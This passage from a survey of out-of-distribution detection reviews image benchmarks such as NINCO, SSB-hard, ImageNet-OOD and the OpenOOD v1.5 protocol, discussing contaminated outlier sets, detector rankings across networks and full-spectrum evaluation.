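Scoring the same detectors before and after cleaning gives the best evidence that contamination distorts comparisons. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing known objects from the Species sample, the share of outliers that a ViT missed fell by 25.6 points with the softmax score and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. The contaminated images had therefore made the Mahalanobis distance's lead look smaller than it was. With one strong detector, more than 85% of the images counted as misses on Species contained a known object.

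### Checking NINCO by hand

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult set requires looking at each picture, because an automatic filter good enough for the job would already solve the problem the benchmark is supposed to test. Their own set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and the rest come from collections of food, scenes and household objects or from new web searches.

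They first used dictionaries, biological classifications and Wikipedia to check that each class was new. They excluded Sumatran orangutans because the everyday name of ImageNet's "orangutan" class fits them too, even though its scientific name covers only the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals don't count as sea lions because they have no external ears.

The three researchers then inspected every picture themselves. Because nobody can remember all 1,000 classes, they displayed a ViT's top five predictions beside each image as a reminder. They removed any image in which a known object was even partly visible, any doubtful case, and any picture that didn't show the new class at all, such as one of animal tracks. The reminders could slightly favour that ViT, because the researchers were more likely to overlook a known object that was missing from its predictions.

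This table shows the share of outliers missed, averaged over NINCO's 64 classes. Relative Mahalanobis takes an input's distance to the nearest class and subtracts its distance to the training data as a whole. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from the main directions of the training features. Relative cosine compares the angles between an image's features and the average features of each class.

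| Score | ViT | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 51.9% | 72.4% |
| Maximum logit | 37.8% | 74.3% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 77.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.7% | 77.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 69.5% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 78.6% |
| Relative cosine | 45.0% | 62.1% |

ViM was the best score for this ViT on the older, contaminated sets, but on NINCO the Mahalanobis distance overtook it and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth place to second. With the softmax score, two ViTs pretrained on images and captions were the strongest networks on the old sets, but on NINCO a ConvNeXt network beat the better of them by only 1.6 points. Clean labels alone don't explain these changes, because NINCO also contains different and often harder classes. The choice of network mattered even more than the choice of test set. The Mahalanobis distance was the best score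 for the ViT but far worse than the softmax score for ResNet-50.

NINCO keeps its classes separate, so it also shows which ones a detector misses. The ViT with the Mahalanobis distance missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, mostly classifying them as sea lions. A ViT trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of the same pictures correctly, even though the two animals look alike. The detector also missed 84% of doughnuts, often confusing them with bagels.

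Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests" to find weaknesses that difficult photographs don't reveal. The tests use simple artificial images, such as plain black or white pictures, which a broken camera might produce. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM and the two Mahalanobis scores each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image.

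### ImageNet-O and ResNet-50

To make ImageNet-O difficult, its creators chose 2,000 images from ImageNet-21K that a ResNet-50 labeled confidently. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, point out that this makes the set difficult for one network with one score, the softmax. They tested 525 networks on it, and ResNet-50 did worst.

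Selection alone can produce a gap like this. Suppose two equally good networks each accept 20% of all outliers, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a benchmark keeps only the images that the first network accepts, the first network misses 100% of them and the second still misses 20%. Selection also gives almost any alternative to the softmax an advantage on ResNet-50. That matters because a new score's advantage may depend on the network. In their own tests, Galil and colleagues replaced the softmax with the maximum logit, and most networks got worse, while some ViTs improved a lot.

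Their alternative gives each network its own test. They measure the network's average confidence on 150 images from each of thousands of ImageNet-21K classes, sort the classes by that average, and take groups of 1,000 classes at 11 levels, from the easiest to the hardest. They then score the network on 50 other images from each class. Most classes turned up at every level of difficulty for at least one network, which suggests that few outliers are hard for every network. The viceroy butterfly is an exception, since all the networks mistook most of the viceroys for monarchs, which look almost the same.

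Detection was close to chance at the hardest level, and contamination may be partly responsible. Galil and colleagues removed classes that were identical to a known class, contained one, or belonged to one, but the audit, which calls this set COOD, found that 38.2% of its images still showed known classes. Networks are confident on classes they were trained on, so sorting by confidence should push the contaminated classes towards the hardest level. If nearly all the images there showed known classes, even a perfect detector would score close to 50%.

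### SSB-hard and the sets still in use

SSB-hard comes from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which the *Open-Set Recognition* paper introduced. The benchmark's new classes were chosen from ImageNet-21K by their distance from the known classes in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. Classes close to the known ones went into the hard set and distant ones into the easy set. The version in OpenOOD v1.5 has 49,000 images in 980 classes.

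A class's position in WordNet doesn't reliably indicate what its pictures show. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any breed in the WordNet tree, but most of its pictures show German shepherds, a known class. In SSB, Bitterwolf and colleagues found rainbow lorikeets labelled as outliers, although "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class. Closeness to known classes in the tree can't be the only cause of the contamination, because SSB-easy had even more. The 41.6% contamination rate for SSB-hard comes from 400 images and a strict definition, applied by a team that was offering a replacement, so a second audit would be useful. But even if the true rate were half as high, a perfect detector that recognised the known objects would score only about 90%.

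Zhang and colleagues removed the overlapping Tiny ImageNet and Places365 images from OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test, but for ImageNet they kept SSB-hard and Textures alongside NINCO. They put SSB-hard in their "near" group because it was difficult, and some of that difficulty may come from its labels.

Anyone who follows the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol for ImageNet still tests on two contaminated sets. In 2025, Li and colleagues also used Textures, along with iNaturalist and the hand-curated *ImageNet-OOD* (2023). The same year, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* called ImageNet-O a "valuable benchmark". Bitterwolf and colleagues also published the 2,715 clean images left over from their audit, so researchers can still use part of the old sets to compare their results with older papers.

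## 2022 to 2026: OpenOOD puts forty methods through one protocol

Replacing faulty images made individual test sets more trustworthy, but published scores were still hard to compare because researchers trained different networks, tuned their detectors differently and chose different outliers. OpenOOD is a public collection of code and datasets for running many detectors under the same conditions. The paper *OpenOOD* described the first version at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. An overlapping team released version 1.5 in June 2023, and Zhang and colleagues published the final paper on it in October 2024.

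### The first version and its faults

The first version had 35 methods and nine benchmarks. One benchmark was MVTec AD, four were class splits from open-set recognition, and four used separate datasets as outliers, with handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet as the known data. *OpenOOD* used one standard network for each known dataset, such as ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and one training recipe. For detectors with a setting to tune, the team tried only five common values. A method therefore couldn't look better just because its developers had trained for longer or tried more settings.

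The team had the resources for only one run per method, and its ImageNet test left out methods that require training. A single run can be misleading. In the later version 1.5, the OpenGAN detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10's far outliers had a standard deviation of 15.5 points over three runs.

Some scores differ between the versions by more than chance would explain. On CIFAR-10's near outliers, the Mahalanobis distance scored 66.5% in the first version and 84.2% in the second, although the outliers were almost the same. The change is about seven times the standard deviation between runs. Version 1.5 also included bug fixes and newly trained networks, so the cause is unclear. A mistake in shared code can do more harm than one in a single paper, because other researchers copy the resulting scores into their own tables.

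The first version's worst fault was in how it tested methods that train on outliers. It gave them the Tiny ImageNet training set, then used Tiny ImageNet's test images, which show the same classes, as near outliers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this turned the task into ordinary supervised classification.

That should have made the scores too high, but outlier exposure got only 76.4% on CIFAR-10's near outliers, ten points below the softmax baseline. Another method, MCD, got 25.7%, far worse than chance. Tiny ImageNet includes some of the known classes, which probably taught these methods to treat cats and dogs as unknown. Outlier exposure's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for an ordinary classifier.

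The first OpenOOD paper concluded that extra outlier data seemed unnecessary, but warned that its training outliers weren't clean. Version 1.5 used better ones, and outlier exposure scored 94.8% on CIFAR-10's near outliers, the highest of any method in the main comparison.

### Datasets and rules in version 1.5

Version 1.5 concentrates on four known datasets. ImageNet-1K is the usual collection of 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset for cheaper experiments.

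| Known data | Near outliers | Far outliers | Outliers for training | Outliers for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes | Part of OpenImage-O |
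| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None | Part of OpenImage-O |

Test outliers must not share classes with the outliers used for training or tuning. To get training outliers for CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes that Tiny ImageNet lacks and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR classes. They found it too hard to collect suitable training outliers for ImageNet-1K.

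Each near group includes a dataset from the same source as the known data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Using a shared source has the same benefit as the class splits in open-set recognition, but the classifier keeps all its known classes.

For the first three datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained every method three times and reported the average and standard deviation. For ImageNet-1K, they mostly used published networks and gave one score per method, which makes small differences between methods hard to interpret.

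The tuning outliers for ImageNet are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the far test sets. Tuning could therefore favour settings that suit far outliers. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, checked whether tuning on OpenOOD's designated outliers inflates scores. They found no inflation on ImageNet or CIFAR-100 when they tuned a single constant in a Mahalanobis distance detector. More flexible detectors did get inflated scores when they could learn from outliers in the same collection as the test outliers.

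Zhang and colleagues also offered a formal definition of "out-of-distribution", which they said earlier work lacked. Let $p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)$ and $p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)$ be the densities of images $x$ with labels $y$. The second distribution is OOD if, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a region $R$, which depends only on $\delta$, with

$$\iint_R p_{\text{OOD}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \iint_R p_{\text{ID}}(x,y)\,dx\,dy < \varepsilon$$

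Under this definition, nearly all the outliers lie where there is essentially no known data. But the definition includes the label, so any class with a new name satisfies it. A German shepherd labelled "police dog" would count as OOD for a classifier trained on German shepherds, because no image in the known data has that label. The definition therefore can't exclude the mislabelled outliers that audits found in SSB-hard.

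### How ImageNet outliers became near or far

The first version of OpenOOD sorted outliers by how they differ from the known data. Near outliers were supposed to differ only in content, and far ones in general appearance too. For ImageNet, the near group had Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O, and the far group had textures, digits and house numbers. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the ImageNet outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them, which moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O from near to far.

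Their conclusion that near outliers remain harder to detect than far ones is therefore a finding for CIFAR but true by construction for ImageNet. The ImageNet result also can't show that detectors struggle with outliers that resemble known classes, because a set can be hard for other reasons, such as the wrong labels in SSB-hard.

The choice of near sets can change which method scores higher. With a ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour score had the best near AUROC of any post-hoc method on ImageNet in the first version, 80.8% against 69.3% for the softmax baseline. In version 1.5 it scored 71.1%, and the baseline scored 76.0%. The baseline's poor result in the first version was probably due in part to ImageNet-O, whose images all get high softmax confidence from a ResNet-50.

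Galil and colleagues' alternative was a separate test for each network. Zhang and colleagues objected that this means running nearly all of ImageNet-21K through every network, and that different detectors would be tested on different images. Fixed groups take less computation and make results easier to compare, but the ImageNet groups depend on which detectors existed in 2023.

### A leaderboard on public data

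OpenOOD includes an evaluator that users can run with a few lines of code. The user loads a network and names a detector, and the evaluator downloads the data and computes the scores. OpenOOD's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six leaderboards. Four follow the standard protocol, and two use full-spectrum detection, in which detectors must also accept known classes whose appearance has changed. Developers score their own methods and submit the results by opening an issue on GitHub.

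All the test images and labels are public, unlike those in Fishyscapes, SegmentMeIfYouCan or the MVTec AD 2 challenge. Only convention stops developers from trying many versions of a method on the test outliers and reporting the best. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions with three runs each, and the standard deviation between runs is half a point, the best version should score about half a point above their average by luck alone. A developer who adjusts the method in response to its test scores could gain much more.

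Public data also let anyone check a published score, look at the images a detector missed, or run old detectors on new networks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used OpenOOD to test 21 detectors on 56 networks, which would be difficult on a server that accepts two uploads a week.

### No single winner

The table shows AUROC, in percent, for some of the methods in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison. The CIFAR-10 results use a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet-1K results use a ResNet-50.

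| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (baseline) | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
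| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |
| LogitNorm (requires training) | 92.33 | 96.74 | 74.62 | 91.54 |

ReAct and ASH change the network's features before computing a score, usually the energy. ReAct caps unusually large values. With a cap of 1.5, the features 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 6.0 would become 0.2, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. ASH sets most of the features to zero and simplifies the rest.

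ASH is the best post-hoc method on ImageNet-1K for both near and far outliers, but on CIFAR-10 it does much worse than the baseline on both. For near outliers, nearest neighbours leads the post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10 but falls almost five points below the baseline on ImageNet-1K. Tajwar and colleagues found in 2021 that the ranking of three detectors changed between small datasets. OpenOOD shows the same problem with nearly 40 methods and much larger datasets.

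But the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K results come from different networks, so the table can't show whether the data or the network hurts ASH on CIFAR-10.

Methods that change training also do better on small datasets. LogitNorm trains the classifier with logits scaled to a fixed length, to reduce overconfidence. On CIFAR-10 it beats the best post-hoc score by 1.7 points on near outliers and 3.3 points on far ones, but on ImageNet-1K it falls below the baseline on near outliers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such methods may need larger models or longer training on ImageNet-1K.

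### Training recipes, architecture and running cost

Augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied, can improve a detector without changing its formula. One such method, AugMix, blends each training image with distorted copies of itself. On ImageNet-1K, training the network with AugMix raised the softmax baseline's near AUROC from 76.02% to 77.49%, and ASH's from 78.17% to 82.16%, the best near result in the paper.

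The general benefit of augmentation is less certain. All six augmentation methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1K raised ASH's near score, but only AugMix also raised its far score. On ImageNet-200, with the same outliers and a smaller network, only AugMix improved ASH's near score, by just half a point.

Krumpl and colleagues studied the effect of training more thoroughly, using 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They averaged AUROC over 21 detectors and eight outlier sets. Among networks less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, which labels 76.2% of ImageNet test images correctly, detection tended to improve with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate networks the correlation was −0.08, so higher accuracy no longer helped and may have hurt slightly.

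Some modern training recipes were particularly bad for detection. Methods that combine different images, such as MixUp and CutMix, made the largest logits of known images and outliers overlap more. ReAct performed much worse on the most accurate networks, while the performance of some other detectors barely changed. Krumpl and colleagues conclude that many detectors are overfitted to the standard training recipe. A ranking based on one ordinary ResNet-50 may therefore not hold for the network someone deploys.

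Changing the architecture also affects the ranking. Zhang and colleagues compared the ResNet-50 with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, on ImageNet-1K. The transformers classified images about five percentage points more accurately but had no clear advantage in detecting outliers. ASH and ReAct, the top two post-hoc methods on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, whereas relative Mahalanobis did better. Developers had designed most of the detectors for networks like ResNets.

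The detectors differ far more in running time than in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues timed them on batches of 200 images, softmax, maximum logit and ReAct added little to the network's own running time. Some others, including nearest neighbours and ASH, could take orders of magnitude longer. Nearest neighbours also has to store features of the training images, which uses memory and may expose private data.

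Some of this extra time may depend on the code rather than the method. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector takes about as long as an ordinary pass through the network, even when combined with ASH.

### OpenOOD in 2026

In June 2026, the *OpenOOD* code page still listed version 1.5 as the latest release, though the number of supported methods had grown to more than 60. The page's source also contained a call for help with version 2.0, which was hidden from readers. Zhang and colleagues had planned to extend version 2 to object detection, segmentation and text.

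Moving beyond classification may not be easy. A first test applied three simple detectors to a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, with textures and scenes as outliers. Each detector did worse than chance on one of the two outlier sets.

Researchers have adopted the benchmark widely. Hong Kong Baptist University's page for *OpenOOD* lists 150 citations of the first paper. *RankOOD* (2025) and *ANTS* (2026), whose detector uses a model trained on images and text, both report results in OpenOOD's near and far groups. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) runs the OpenOOD tests the same way an earlier paper did, so that readers can compare the two papers' results directly. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) uses version 1.5 because that version separates the near and far groups, and finds that the best detector for image-and-text models depends on both the known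 dataset and the model.

Park and colleagues' paper shows how little had changed at the top for ordinary classifiers. Their detector, FOLD, measures how sharply the energy curves as the features change. Let $w_k$ be the final layer's weights for class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability of that class. The score then works out to

$$S_{\text{FOLD}}(x) = \sum_k p_k \lVert w_k - \bar{w} \rVert^2, \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_k p_k w_k$$

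The score is zero if the classifier puts all its probability on one class, and high if it splits it between classes whose weights are very different. Before computing the probabilities, FOLD divides each feature vector by its length raised to the power $\alpha$, so that long vectors don't make every prediction look certain.

Each score below is an average over all of a benchmark's outlier sets, both near and far. FOLD-R combines FOLD with ReAct, and FOLD-A combines it with ASH.

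| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 92.19 | 81.66 | 88.52 | 82.55 | 86.23 |
| ReAct | 89.31 | 80.52 | 88.13 | 87.15 | 86.28 |
| ASH | 77.42 | 79.79 | 89.29 | 88.71 | 83.80 |
| FOLD | 92.46 | 81.94 | 88.65 | 85.74 | 87.20 |
| FOLD-R | 92.30 | 82.22 | 89.07 | 88.04 | 87.91 |
| FOLD-A | 89.43 | 81.98 | 89.68 | 88.28 | 87.34 |

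A different method leads on each of the four benchmarks, and ASH is still first on ImageNet-1K. The comparison omits some later methods, such as SCALE, which rescales features without deleting any. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) introduced SCALE and reported state-of-the-art results.

FOLD-R has the best average, 1.63 points above ReAct, but that advantage depends on the choice of $\alpha$. The best value was close to 1 on CIFAR and around 0.2 on ImageNet. When Park and colleagues chose $\alpha$ automatically using only known images, the three versions averaged between 86.15% and 86.24%, no better than ReAct. Matching the older methods without tuning on outliers is still useful, since a deployed system may have none.

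### Different choices in pytorch-ood

Researchers can also use pytorch-ood, a separate library that Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier introduced in *PyTorch-OOD* (2022). Kirchheim, Langer and Ortmeier's *pytorch-ood* followed in October 2026, shortly after the library's version 0.4.0. The library covers image classification, segmentation and text (UW-Madison Data Science, *PyTorch-OOD*), a wider range of tasks than OpenOOD's main benchmarks. It can run several detectors on a whole benchmark and saves time by reusing the network's stored outputs.

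The download counter pepy.tech's *pytorch-ood* had recorded almost 80,000 downloads, though this includes automated ones and so overstates the number of users.

Zhang and colleagues criticised the library's choice of tests. As of May 2023, it had 19 methods and still included ImageNet-O and the shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet pictures, which have resizing artefacts. The library has had several releases since, so these criticisms may no longer fully apply.

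They also objected that its tests reward detectors for flagging known classes shown in an unusual style or in damaged images. A detector that flags a drawing of a dog would get credit in such a test but lose points in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test. Neither choice suits every application, because an alarm is a nuisance when the classifier can still recognise the dog but may prevent a mistake when it can't, as with a badly blurred scan in the MOOD challenge.

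### Mostly progress on far outliers

On ImageNet, most of the improvement over the 2016 softmax baseline has been on far outliers. Of the 18 other post-hoc detectors with ImageNet-1K results in Zhang and colleagues' main table, 14 beat the baseline on far outliers but only six did on near ones. The median detector was 4.2 points better than the baseline on far outliers and 1.8 points worse on near ones.

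The result is even clearer on ImageNet-200 with the same outliers, where ten of 19 detectors beat the baseline on the far group but only one did on the near group. That detector was the softmax with an adjusted temperature, which gained 0.35 points. ASH, which led the near group on ImageNet-1K, scored about a point below the baseline on ImageNet-200.

On ImageNet-1K, ASH cut the baseline's ranking error (100% minus the AUROC) by 71% for far outliers, from 14.8% to 4.3%, but by only 9% for near outliers, from 24.0% to 21.8%. Park and colleagues average all five outlier sets, which hides this difference. On that average, ASH beats the baseline by 7.2 points, and nearly 90% of that gain comes from the three far sets.

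The way Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets explains some of this. Wrong labels in SSB-hard also shrink the measured differences between detectors. At the contamination rate from Bitterwolf and colleagues' 2023 audit, a true gain of 2.7 points on both near sets would be measured as about 2.1, close to what ASH achieved. That difference of roughly 0.6 points is far too small to explain why the gain on far outliers is so much larger, at 10.5 points.

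Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler reason: earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far outliers, so they had little chance to notice when a new method did nothing for harder ones.

There may be almost no room left for progress on the ImageNet far group. With the audit's contamination rates, a perfect detector that treats images of known objects as normal would average about 95%, slightly below ASH's 95.74%. Unless those rates are too high for the images OpenOOD uses, part of ASH's score must come from flagging images that contain known objects. The same calculation gives a limit of about 90% for the near group, well above the 82.16% that ASH reached with AugMix.

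On CIFAR-10, progress was more balanced between near and far outliers. LogitNorm cut the baseline's ranking error by 36% for near outliers and 65% for far ones, and the nearest-neighbour method improved detection of both by more than two points. So researchers found better ways to detect similar-looking classes on small datasets, but these methods mostly failed to carry over to ImageNet.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) suggests that hard outliers remain a problem even for much stronger networks. It takes its outliers from ImageNet's own validation set and tests 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers, including recent large pretrained ones. The lowest FPR95 for any detector and classifier pair was 64.4%. Detectors that reshape features or weights were the weakest group, although ASH and ReAct, which are of this kind, had led OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results. Scores from the Mahalanobis family were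 the best, or within 2.3 points of the best, on every network.

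## 2022 to 2026: detection when familiar things look different

A detector that finds new classes is of limited use if it also flags familiar objects that look a little different. OpenOOD's standard tests can't reveal this fault, because their normal images closely resemble the training images. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed full-spectrum tests, which count altered images of known classes as normal.

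They built three benchmarks. In the first, a network learns the handwritten digits of MNIST. The normal test images are 10,000 MNIST digits, 26,032 photographed house numbers and 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection, and the hardest outliers are letters on a similar background. The second uses CIFAR-10, with corrupted copies of its images and ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes also counted as normal. In the third, a network learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source. The detector should accept chest X-rays from two other sources and flag CT scans and bone X-rays.

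The table gives AUROC in percent. SEM is Yang and colleagues' own detector.

| Test | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits against letters, ordinary | 88.8 | 99.7 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| Digits against letters, full-spectrum | 32.5 | 25.5 | 79.1 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-10, near outliers, full-spectrum | 71.6 | 65.9 | 72.5 | 75.7 |
| Chest X-rays, near outliers, full-spectrum | 21.7 | 45.5 | 80.0 | 97.2 |

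The energy score's detection performance fell from nearly perfect to much worse than chance when the normal images included other styles of digit. Those styles make up 78% of the normal images, so the full-spectrum score is a poor measure of performance on ordinary MNIST digits.

SEM tries to cancel out style. It takes the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer activations, which mostly reflect an image's style, as a vector $u(x)$. The last-layer features $h(x)$ reflect both style and content. If the two are independent, dividing one probability by the other leaves only content:

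$$S_{\text{SEM}}(x) = -\log \frac{p(h(x))}{p(u(x))}$$

A house number has an improbable style for a network trained on MNIST, but that lowers both probabilities and so has little effect on the ratio. The correction makes very different outliers harder to detect, because their style is useful evidence. In the X-ray test, SEM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs was only 52.5%, compared with 77.1% for the Mahalanobis distance.

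Yang and colleagues also tried the style part alone on the ordinary MNIST test, where it reached an AUROC of 99.8% on the letters and at least 99.9% on five other outlier sets. So a detector could score almost perfectly on this popular test without any information about which character an image shows, much as Ahmed and Courville's pixel model had done on CIFAR-10.

### What a pooled score hides

OpenOOD v1.5 brought full-spectrum detection to ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues kept the outliers from the standard test and added three sets of images to the 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs on the normal side: 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths; all of ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in forms such as paintings, cartoons and toys; and all of ImageNet-V2, which contains newer photographs of the same 1,000 classes.

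On near outliers, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC. The softmax baseline fell from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS, a method that trains the classifier to use groups of related classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%.

Even these figures understate the problem, because they average over ordinary and altered images. AUROC counts pairs of one normal image and one outlier, so the pooled score is a weighted mean. With $n_c$ clean and $n_s$ shifted images, and AUROCs of $A_c$ and $A_s$ on each group,

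$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{n_c A_c + n_s A_s}{n_c + n_s}$$

According to Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, ImageNet-R has 30,000 images and ImageNet-V2 comes in three versions of 10,000. If Zhang and colleagues used one version, there are 50,000 shifted images, and the baseline's AUROC on those alone is

$$A_s = \frac{95 \times 60.79 - 45 \times 76.02}{50} \approx 47\%$$

This figure is calculated from the published results; Zhang and colleagues did not report it. If they used all three versions, it is 51%. Either way, the softmax score is useless for distinguishing a known class with a new look from a new class that is hard to detect. The same calculation gives about 60% for MOS, so its lead over the baseline on shifted images is about 13 points, rather than the five points in the pooled scores.

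The pooled score also depends on how many shifted images the organisers include. If they included 10,000 in the same proportions, the unchanged baseline detector would score about 71%.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the classifier's accuracy falls from 76.18% on the clean images to 54.35% on the pooled ones. By the same arithmetic, it labels only about 35% of the shifted images correctly (or 40% with all three versions of ImageNet-V2). Detectors in the full-spectrum test are therefore expected to accept many images that the classifier gets wrong.

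Training on more varied images improved detection. SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, scored 61.21% on near outliers with the ordinary network and 69.66% with one trained using AugMix, the best full-spectrum result on near outliers. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) later tested post-hoc detectors that reshape features and found that a version of ASH still did best on the full-spectrum ImageNet tests.

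### New classes that look like the old ones

Full-spectrum tests add changes in appearance to the normal images. *ImageNet-OOD* instead tries to remove such changes from the outliers. It takes 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected images in the same way as for the 1,000 known classes.

The Princeton team removed every class above or below a known class in the WordNet tree. They also removed all living things, because the tree misses overlaps among them, such as the one between police dogs and German shepherds. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, which ruled out violas because they look like violins. They spent another six hours removing mislabelled images.

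They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks, and the table gives the average AUROC. In the first three columns, the detector must separate known classes from new ones. In the last column, it must separate correctly labelled ImageNet photographs from both mislabelled ones and new classes.

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | Errors and new classes |
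|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| Maximum cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 84.8 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 81.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 55.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 65.9 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 65.7 |

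On OpenImage-O, a dataset from a different source, ASH beat the softmax baseline by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH was slightly worse than the baseline, ViM was level with it, and no detector beat it by as much as one point. The third column compares shifted known classes directly with new ones, and the baseline's 48.0% is close to the 47% calculated from OpenOOD's results. All the newer detectors did worse than the baseline on this test, so they were more likely than the baseline to score a painting of a known object as stranger than a photograph of an unknown one.

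Some of the weak results may have come from poor settings. The team used the settings each method's developers recommended for ImageNet, which may not suit all 13 networks. ReAct did worse than the baseline even on OpenImage-O, although it did well on OpenOOD's far outliers with a single ResNet-50. Because ImageNet-OOD leaves out living things, it also can't test some of the hardest cases, such as telling a viceroy butterfly from a monarch.

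But other experiments by the same team suggest that detectors react strongly to appearance. When they enlarged a photograph of an ostrich, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence. Before the change, the photograph scored as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images on energy, ViM and ReAct. Afterwards, it scored as more normal than 84% of them on energy and about 61% on the other two.

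The team also tried detectors on five networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so every AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROC was about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors rated blurry pictures as anomalous and noisy ones as normal. Some of their response to blur and noise therefore doesn't come from what the network has learned.

Detectors also respond to new content. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) graded ImageNet-21K images by how much their content and appearance differed from the known data. Most detectors' AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest change in content to the largest, though GradNorm and RankFeat barely changed. Detection worked best when the content differed greatly but the appearance did not.

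### Whether the classifier is right

The last column of the ImageNet-OOD table reflects a different idea of what a detector is for. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that most papers on OOD detection describe the goal as preventing a classifier's silent mistakes, but test whether detectors recognise a change of dataset. They argue that a detector meant to prevent mistakes should be judged by whether it catches them, whatever their cause.

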